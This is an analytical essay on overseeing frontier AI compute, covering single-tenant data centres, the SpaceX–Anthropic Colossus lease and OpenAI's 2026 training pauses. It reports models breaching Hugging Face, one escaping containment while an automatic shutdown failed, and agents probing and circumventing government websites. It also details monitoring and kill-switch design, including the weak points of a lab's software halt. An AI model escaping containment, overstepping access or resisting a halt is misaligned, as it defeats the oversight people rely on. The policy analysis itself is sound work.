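Amazon does not develop Claude, so overseeing Anthropic would not mean overseeing itself, but it is less independent of its customer than an ordinary cloud company is. It shares in Anthropic's profits, helps design the machines and would lose a great deal if the two fell out. The argument that single-tenant sites weaken provider oversight rests on these facts. That argument is strong when the provider has to use its own judgement, such as in deciding whether to accept a customer's explanation, report a suspicion or suspend service without an order.

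The argument is weaker for duties that leave no room for judgement. A provider that must report the number of chips, the monthly electricity use or the dates of an outage would have to lie to protect its tenant. Amazon and Oracle are listed companies that sell to governments and thousands of other customers, and a proven lie to a regulator could harm them more than an awkward report would. Financial ties may even improve the available information, because a supplier that invests in a lab has its own reason to track the lab's plans.

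A single-tenant site also removes one of the better objections to closer monitoring. If a legislature ordered AWS to weaken the protections in its Nitro cards everywhere, banks and hospitals would be less protected too, but an order limited to New Carlisle would affect only Anthropic. Anthropic would still have a strong case for keeping its models secret from a competitor, and a thief who broke into the monitoring system could get access to the work of one of the world's leading labs. A regulator might therefore prefer to install its own instruments and keep the readings from Amazon.

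### The site as a place to inspect

Large sites built for one lab are hard to overlook. Epoch AI, a private research group with no power to enter a data centre, has identified who owns and who uses the chips at Abilene and Project Rainier, and has estimated the size of both sites. For Abilene it used company statements, regulatory filings, satellite and drone pictures, and a model that estimates power use from the cooling equipment. An official inspector could start from a list like Epoch's instead of searching for AI training among some 200 neoclouds and the large cloud companies.

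The method is less reliable where fewer clues are visible from outside. New Carlisle, like many of Amazon's data centres, has no external cooling equipment, so there is less on the roof to count. Epoch AI's estimate there relies on satellite pictures, regulatory filings, the efficiency of the chips and other people's reporting. None of the evidence at either site shows what the chips are computing.

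An inspector with the right to enter could learn a good deal more, for example by installing a site-wide power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated. If the meter detected training at a shared site, the inspector would have to work out whose it was, but at Abilene only one lab could be responsible. Everyone already expects training there, so the meter would be more useful for helping to confirm that the lab had stopped training after promising to. It could not show that the lab had stopped training a particular model if the lab was now training another.

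Limits on network speed, which can block large training runs but not chatbots, would also be easier to apply at a single-tenant site. They would affect only that site's lab, while on a shared cluster they could disrupt unrelated customers. An inspector could verify the limits by examining the switches in one place, but would still need the provider's cooperation or a legal order.

Relying on known sites has a weakness because every leading lab uses more than one. Project Rainier alone is in three states. Besides Amazon, Anthropic rents from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, and its orchestration software is built to move work among them. According to AIStockWire, $250 billion of OpenAI's commitments are for Microsoft's cloud, close to the Oracle total. If inspectors halted a run at New Carlisle, Anthropic could in principle continue from a checkpoint elsewhere, although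 it might have to adapt the software to different chips.

Even a careful reader of public documents would struggle to list all the places. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a network and cloud company, but the prospectus doesn't name it, and Cape Fear Advisors found the deal in Akamai's filings. The link with CoreWeave appeared only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. These documents are written for shareholders, so they may omit a supplier whose cluster would interest a safety inspector. OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

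The provider's dependence on a single tenant is a reason not to let the provider decide whether to intervene, but the site's size and visibility make it a good place for government inspectors. They would need a right of entry and a rule requiring labs to declare every large cluster they use. Inspectors could then compare a lab's declaration with its suppliers' invoices, since the suppliers have different interests from the lab and would be unlikely to make the same omissions by accident.

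### When the lab leases the building itself

Anthropic has begun to obtain computing power without going through a cloud company. Its S-1 describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026 and that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects to direct a growing share of its spending on computing power to this plan, partly to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it.

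Anthropic will own very little of this. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The Australian bank Macquarie and Singapore's state investment fund GIC will own and pay for a group of new American data centres that Anthropic will rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Anthropic has also discussed becoming the direct tenant of up to 1 gigawatt of capacity from a developer owned mainly by the investment firm Apollo (The Information, *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*).

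The chips come from a separate company, Broadcom, which makes chips and networking equipment and leases hardware to an Anthropic subsidiary. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes, so it is lending Anthropic the money to pay it. Rijo gives the normal interest rate as 9 per cent a year. Broadcom has much the same reason as Amazon to want the machines to run without interruption.

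In terms of oversight, this arrangement is at the opposite end of the range from managed platforms. Anthropic would run the operating systems, the scheduler, and probably the machines' control plane. The building's manager would know the tenant's identity and electricity use, and could cut the power in an emergency. Broadcom would know how many chips it delivered, and might learn more when they broke. Depending on the contract, the manager's staff might also repair servers, which would give them physical access to the machines but no view of the jobs.

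Most rules written for cloud providers would not cover such a site. SB 1047's duties for cluster operators would not have applied to a lab using its own cluster, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would probably not have applied to a landlord that rents out only a building with electricity and cooling. A legislature could require landlords or chip lessors to keep records, but the records would show only the site's size and power use, which Epoch AI can already estimate from outside.

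Oversight would then depend on people the lab itself admits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. These evaluators could ask to see the scheduler's records, which Oracle and AWS probably cannot read today. But they would need Anthropic's permission, which it could withdraw unless a law or binding agreement guaranteed their access.

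## Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 supercomputer

In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February, built the site to train its model Grok. Because Grok competes with Claude, SpaceX might gain if Anthropic's machines stopped. Amazon, another of Anthropic's compute providers, would lose money because it owns a large stake in the company.

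Soon after the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Both companies describe a more ordinary right in their filings, under which either can end the lease on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

### Why SpaceX had a supercomputer to spare

By May, Musk's company had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Musk gave this as a reason he was willing to lease the older one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

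The site holds H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Mixing chips is inefficient for a single large training run, because the faster servers have to wait for the slower ones. It matters much less for a chatbot, because small groups of chips can answer different users separately. Anthropic planned to use the new capacity mainly to run inference for Claude's subscribers.

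Anthropic needed the lease because it was short of chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter. The lease let SpaceX earn income from idle machines before selling shares to the public, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) adds that it also let Musk strike at a bigger rival, OpenAI's Sam Altman.

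SpaceX owns and operates the Colossus sites, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It supplies Anthropic with GPUs, CPUs, storage and networks under "Cloud Services Agreements". The name doesn't show who runs the scheduler. Anthropic probably runs the scheduler in Memphis too, because it has its own software for distributing jobs among clouds, and labs of its size usually rent bare metal.

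### Price, length and notice

Press accounts of the lease seem to conflict. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes payments over three years, while Gizmodo described a lease of only 180 days. Constantin and The Deep Dive give $1.25 billion a month as the price of Colossus 1, but the deal had expanded to include part of Colossus 2 by the time SpaceX disclosed that price.

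According to SpaceX's June filing, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, including Colossus 1, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. If each GPU cost the same, Colossus 1 would account for roughly $850 million of the monthly fee. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The first version of the filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, included the notice period but not the three-month wait.

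Musk described the deal on 28 May as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". His figure matches the filing's three months plus 90 days' notice if the 180 days already include the notice. Read literally, his post puts the notice after the 180 days, which makes the commitment 90 days longer. Under the filing's terms, in June Anthropic was committed to paying at most $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the sum in Bloomberg's headline.

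The companies then enlarged the deal. In September, Reuters saw a filing in which Anthropic gave a maximum of $84.5 billion, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic raised the maximum to $120.5 billion in its public filing of 26 October. The table's earliest exit dates come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' accounts.

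| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December |
| Total if the deal runs to its end | $43.75 to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
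| Length of notice | 90 days, by either company | 90 days, by either company |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The October terms make the lease harder to leave in the short run. Even if both companies gave notice as early as they could, Anthropic would pay up to $18.6 billion for December to May, a small part of the $120.5 billion maximum.

The notice clause seems to be a standard SpaceX term, not one designed for Anthropic or for a lab that SpaceX considered dangerous. Google rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and either company can give 90 days' notice after December 2026, according to the filing quoted in robonomics' *SpaceX*. Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source AI, has a similar clause in its $150 million-a-month contract, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

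### Musk's condition

Musk compared the lease to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites on fair terms. He wrote that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, and that it could take the computing power back if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

The condition was not in the press release, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether it was in the contract. SpaceX's summary for investors covers the price, term, notice and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but includes no right that depends on Anthropic's conduct. This is weak evidence that no such right exists, because a summary can leave out clauses. Cloud contracts, including AWS's, commonly allow the provider to suspend customers for unlawful or harmful use, and SpaceX's may well contain a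 similar clause.

Outsiders cannot check, because SpaceX did not file the agreements. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, asked about this, SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". Rijo reviewed the documents attached to Anthropic's own filing and found no contract for cloud services there either.

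*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes a post in which Musk gave a second reason for taking the machines back: "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". SpaceX's filing supports this reason by presenting the ability to return capacity to its own projects as an advantage of the deal. The filings document a way for SpaceX to recover the chips for Grok, but the evidence for a right to recover them for humanity's sake is a post.

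### Who would judge, and on what evidence

The programmer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity. This is likely unless the contract sends disputes to someone else, because Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and his shares let him elect a majority of its board.

In February 2026 Elon Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" and accused Anthropic of stealing training data, according to the Miami Herald. In May, after spending time with its senior staff, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector". Meeting a customer's staff is a reasonable first check, and few providers are known to ask a lab about safety before renting to it. But customers can't plan around a standard that depends on one person's impression, and outsiders can't verify that he has applied it consistently.

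If Anthropic runs bare metal, SpaceX would also have little evidence of its own. It would have only the outside readings available to any bare-metal lessor, and could not see users' questions or Claude's answers.

Suppose a criminal used Claude to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. Claude's answer might come from the Memphis site or from a chip at Amazon or Google, and only Anthropic's records would show which. The attack would usually run on the criminal's machines, so SpaceX would see no suspicious traffic leaving the site. SpaceX would probably learn of the attack from the news, the police or Anthropic.

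That might be enough to meet the condition as Musk worded it. He referred to actions by Anthropic's AI without limiting them to work done at Colossus, so SpaceX would not need to show that its own chips were involved. This breadth also makes the condition less useful as a safety measure, because if SpaceX took back Colossus 1, Claude could serve fewer people but Anthropic could keep running the same model elsewhere.

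SpaceX has an advantage over an ordinary landlord in interpreting outside readings. It used these machines to train Grok, so it may have kept records of the power and traffic that known jobs produced on them. These would be a rough version of Scher and Thiergart's baseline, made without reading Anthropic's code. They might help SpaceX notice if Anthropic switched from serving users to training a large model, but they would not help it decide whether that model was harmful.

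The same readings could be commercially useful. Because Colossus 1 mainly serves Claude's users, its power draw over a day might give a competitor a rough idea of demand for Claude. Anthropic also has to load its finished models onto machines that a rival owns. Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of the models, which would help in a lawsuit after a theft but wouldn't prevent the theft. Encryption and confidential computing could reduce the risk of theft, but whether Anthropic uses them in Memphis is not public.

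### Options short of ending the lease

SpaceX could start by asking Anthropic for an explanation, or for access to its records of a particular incident. Anthropic might agree in order to keep the machines, though it would have good reason to prefer a review by an independent assessor to one by a competitor.

SpaceX could also switch off some of the servers, as any bare-metal lessor can. Since Anthropic is the only tenant at Colossus 1, this would not interrupt anyone else's work. Colossus 2 also hosts Reflection and SpaceX's own training of Grok 5, so SpaceX would have to pick out Anthropic's servers there. If SpaceX blocked the Memphis site's internet connection, the machines would stay on but could not serve Claude's users.

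Taking any of these steps without notice would risk a breach of contract unless the agreements allow suspension. If a suspension excused Anthropic from paying, a complete shutdown would also cost SpaceX about $100 million a day at the December rate. In an emergency, SpaceX might act first and argue about the contract afterwards, and a court would then have to decide what "harm humanity" meant, or whether the phrase had any legal force.

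The provider could reduce Anthropic's supply in a more orderly way by giving notice on one agreement and keeping the other. But this could not take effect before April 2027, and it would give Anthropic three months to prepare.

### Notice and enforcement

| | Notice clause | Right to reclaim for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Both companies' filings | Musk's post |
| Who can use it | Either company | SpaceX |
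| Grounds | None stated | Harm to humanity, undefined |
| Evidence needed | None | Not stated |
| First use | January 2027 | Not stated |
| Warning to the customer | 90 days | Not stated |

The notice clause is a poor safety measure because it is slow. Even if every chip at Colossus 1 were no faster than an H100, the site could perform about 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. That is nearly six times the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, so a lab could finish a large training run, copy the model and leave before the notice expired. A right to suspend service immediately would solve this problem only if the provider could recognise a dangerous run in time.

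The notice clause gives SpaceX more commercial leverage than Musk's condition does, because SpaceX can give notice without defining harm or proving it. If it gave notice in January, Anthropic's customers and regulators might never learn whether it did so over safety, to get chips for Grok or to weaken a competitor.

### A safety condition or a rival's leverage

On the favourable reading, SpaceX is doing what advocates of provider-level oversight want. It examined a customer before signing, announced a condition and kept a practical way to leave. It also told the SEC that it could use the capacity for its own models or easily rent it to others, because frontier computing power is scarce. If so, it can refuse a customer more easily than Oracle, which relied on a single tenant when it rented a building for 15 years.

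SpaceX's finances have since weakened that argument. In the third quarter, a customer it listed only as Customer B supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg later reported that the customer was Anthropic. Losing Anthropic would reduce SpaceX's revenue until it found other tenants, so SpaceX has a financial reason to overlook misconduct, although as a competitor it also has a reason to exaggerate it.

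Willison called Musk's condition "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. The concern is reasonable even if Musk was sincere, because he would be judging Claude while also selling Grok. Euronews reports that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women over nine days in early 2026, along with imagery of minors, and that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. SpaceX has not said publicly what harm by Grok would lead it to take computing power away from its own developers.

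Anthropic's other suppliers also compete with it, so the conflict of interest is not unique to SpaceX. The SpaceX lease stands out for how soon SpaceX can leave and how much Anthropic buys from it. The full fee is about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put Anthropic's expected spending under longer-term commitments to other suppliers at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. It also noted that SpaceX's supply could end before the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

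Such a lease could include an impartial safety condition. The contract would have to define the harm, name an outside assessor, specify which records Anthropic must show the assessor, and allow a partial suspension before a complete one. SpaceX could apply the same terms to Google, Reflection and its own Grok team. Even then, ending Reflection's access would not stop people from using an open model they had already downloaded.

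### The lease by December 2026

SpaceX had not taken Colossus 1 back by late November. Musk said the two companies were instead discussing expansion and that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*, on the German website Dr. Web). That is more than 30 times the power of Colossus 1.

A request of that size gives SpaceX leverage outside its existing contracts. SpaceX can refuse to sell Anthropic more, or attach conditions to the sale, without breaching an agreement or proving that Claude has harmed anyone. It could do this immediately, and Anthropic's existing service would continue.

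## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

SpaceX has not used its power to take machines back from Anthropic. In the best-documented halts of 2026, the customer stopped its own work. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer, and again from 20 September to 1 October. It could stop some jobs and keep others running because it controls the software that runs them. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what stopped and for how long.

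### The summer pause

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, letting some resume and requiring changes to others first.

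On 7 August, OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, after it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

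OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra or cyber research, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

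"Pause" therefore covered a two-week stop, a run that never started, and many jobs that restarted at different times. OpenAI did not say which day the two weeks began.

OpenAI let jobs resume once it had moved them to an environment that met the new security standard, starting with safety research. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. If an alert suggests a serious security breach, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

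### The September pause

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed to end the run, which continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

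OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates this pause from 20 September, but the company announced it only around 25 September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the decision came that day, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped the affected run on the 20th and the rest of the work later. Either way, the pause lasted eleven days and was not public for the first five.

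OpenAI said it would resume training once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which testers attack the company's own safeguards. It planned to start a new run with alignment improvements instead of continuing to train the model involved. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it aspires to eventually turn this documentation into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use. The pause ended on 1 October.

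OpenAI set these conditions and judged whether it had met them. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A decision to pause probably takes a similar route, but OpenAI did not name the person or committee responsible in its August post.

### How OpenAI stops one job

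In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for halting jobs. It tracks research jobs that generate model output, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the longest delay between a decision to stop a job and the end of its output is 35 seconds.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the program briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

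Refusing output is enough to halt reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. It would not halt the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text without generating any. OpenAI presumably cancels those runs through its scheduler.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for an hour before anyone ordered it to stop. OpenAI has since removed the human decision for one kind of breach. Training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

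Each step depends on software that a bare-metal customer controls. The system needs a list of jobs, a way to match each request to a job, and a program that will refuse the request. Oracle and AWS have none of these on a bare-metal server. CoreWeave could cancel a job on its Self-Service clusters, but it would not have the monitors OpenAI uses to identify which job to cancel.

Cutting power to the servers might take effect faster than Control Room, but it would stop everything running on them. Cutting the network fits an incident like September's better. Blocking the connection between a research cluster and the internet would contain a model that had got online, even if the provider didn't know which job was responsible. The model would keep running inside the cluster, and any chatbot served from the same machines would go offline.

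OpenAI's move to offline training could make it easier for its compute provider to detect or stop illegitimate traffic. Ordinarily, a bare-metal provider can't tell whether traffic leaving a customer's servers is legitimate. If OpenAI told Oracle which servers should never contact the internet, Oracle could treat any outside connection from them as an alarm, or block it at a DPU that the customer's software cannot reach. There is no public sign that the two companies have such an arrangement.

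If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers until Control Room works again. A provider that knew which servers Control Room ran on might be able to halt OpenAI's frontier research by disconnecting them. Customer services use separate systems, so ChatGPT could stay online. But OpenAI built Control Room to survive failures elsewhere, and it probably has backups that the provider would also have to find.

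### Who outside OpenAI knew

Public sources do not show whether any compute provider, regulator or outside evaluator took part in either pause or confirmed that training had stopped. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations, but named none. The press reports of the September pause mention no provider.

OpenAI warned the US federal agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways over the summer. Australian authorities learned in September that an agent had got around restrictions on a government website in June. These notices were about the agencies' own systems, and an agency that receives one still has no way to check whether a training run in Texas has stopped.

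OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the European Union's AI Act, has a section on reporting safety incidents to outsiders, but such a report would still be OpenAI's own account. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, after the pause had ended. In it, the institute acknowledges that risks now emerge during development, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

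The US Senate may be better placed to get evidence because it is already investigating the Hugging Face breach. Senators could ask for OpenAI's job records from July onwards, but they would be examining the pauses months later.

### Which readings could have confirmed a pause

A provider could not have confirmed either pause from its invoices, because customers generally pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. Other readings would have been more informative.

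| Reading | Who holds it | What it could have shown in September | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power draw | Provider | A fall, if many chips went idle | Which work had stopped |
| Power draw of each rack | Provider, if it measures racks separately | Which servers went quiet, and when | Whether the work had moved elsewhere |
| Traffic between servers | Provider, at the switches | The end of large jobs that used many servers | Which models those jobs were training |
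| Storage traffic | Whoever runs the storage | The end of regular checkpoints | Whether smaller runs continued |
| Job records and halt logs | OpenAI | Which jobs stopped, and when | Whether the records were complete |

The summer pause would have been especially hard to see. OpenAI's largest run had not started, so there was no fall in power to measure. The chips freed by the two-week stop could have gone to smaller runs or to serving customers, keeping the site's power draw high. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining, because part of it, generating the model's attempts, is inference. Experiments with power meters have relied on the regular rhythm of training, so a meter might have missed some of these runs even while they were active.

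The September pause was broader and should have left clearer traces. Some providers already collect data for finding faults that could also show a pause. CoreWeave monitors GPUs, servers and the network for changes such as a rise in "collective execution time", which is how long a group of chips takes to exchange results. If a large run stopped, those exchanges would stop too. A provider without software on the servers would have to look for that stop in network traffic.

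Even a clear drop in activity would not show which model had been training. OpenAI suspended work on its "most capable" models, and only OpenAI knows which models that included. It also rents from several companies, so low activity in Abilene would not rule out training elsewhere.

The best evidence would come from comparing OpenAI's records with its providers' readings. If the halt log showed that a job on 600 servers stopped at noon on 20 September, an evaluator could ask the provider whether power and traffic on those servers fell then. One match might be a coincidence, but dozens across several providers would be convincing, because OpenAI could not easily invent a log afterwards to fit readings it had never seen.

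An evaluator could still make this comparison if the providers have kept their readings from September. It would help settle whether the wider pause began on the 20th or around the 25th. The evaluator would need OpenAI's permission or a legal order to get the logs, and the providers might need OpenAI's consent to release readings about its work.

### Relying on the lab's own switch

The main argument for letting OpenAI decide when to halt its own models is that it knows more about them than a provider does. Its monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, while a provider sees electricity use and network traffic. OpenAI can stop one job and leave ChatGPT running, which disrupts it much less than a power cut would, so it is likely to act on weaker evidence than a provider would. It has also shown that it will accept some sacrifice. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research"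 from the summer's security work, and its monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the monitored inference. It expects to pause again as its models develop.

A pause by the customer also avoids the conflict of interest that makes providers reluctant to act. OpenAI presumably kept paying rent in September, so its providers lost no revenue. If Oracle had forced the same pause, the two companies might have gone to court.

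The September incident is direct evidence that a lab's own switch can fail. Control Room may well be more reliable than the shutdown that failed, but its reliability and its 35-second limit are OpenAI's own claims. A model could also attack a software switch meant to stop it. OpenAI's design partly addresses that risk by refusing output when someone tampers with the system. A provider's control over power and network connections would still work if a model had taken over the servers' software.

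The lab also decides when a problem is serious enough to stop for. In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both judgements may have been right, since the companies had different models and safeguards. But a lab that stops alone loses time to its competitors, and labs that stop together face legal risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

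A contract could make the provider a backup for halting research without asking it to judge the lab's work. OpenAI could give Oracle a list of research servers and authorise it to disconnect them whenever OpenAI's security staff asked, or whenever Control Room reported that a halt had failed. Oracle would not need to see any jobs. This would help if a switch malfunctioned or a model resisted being stopped, but not if the lab had decided to continue.
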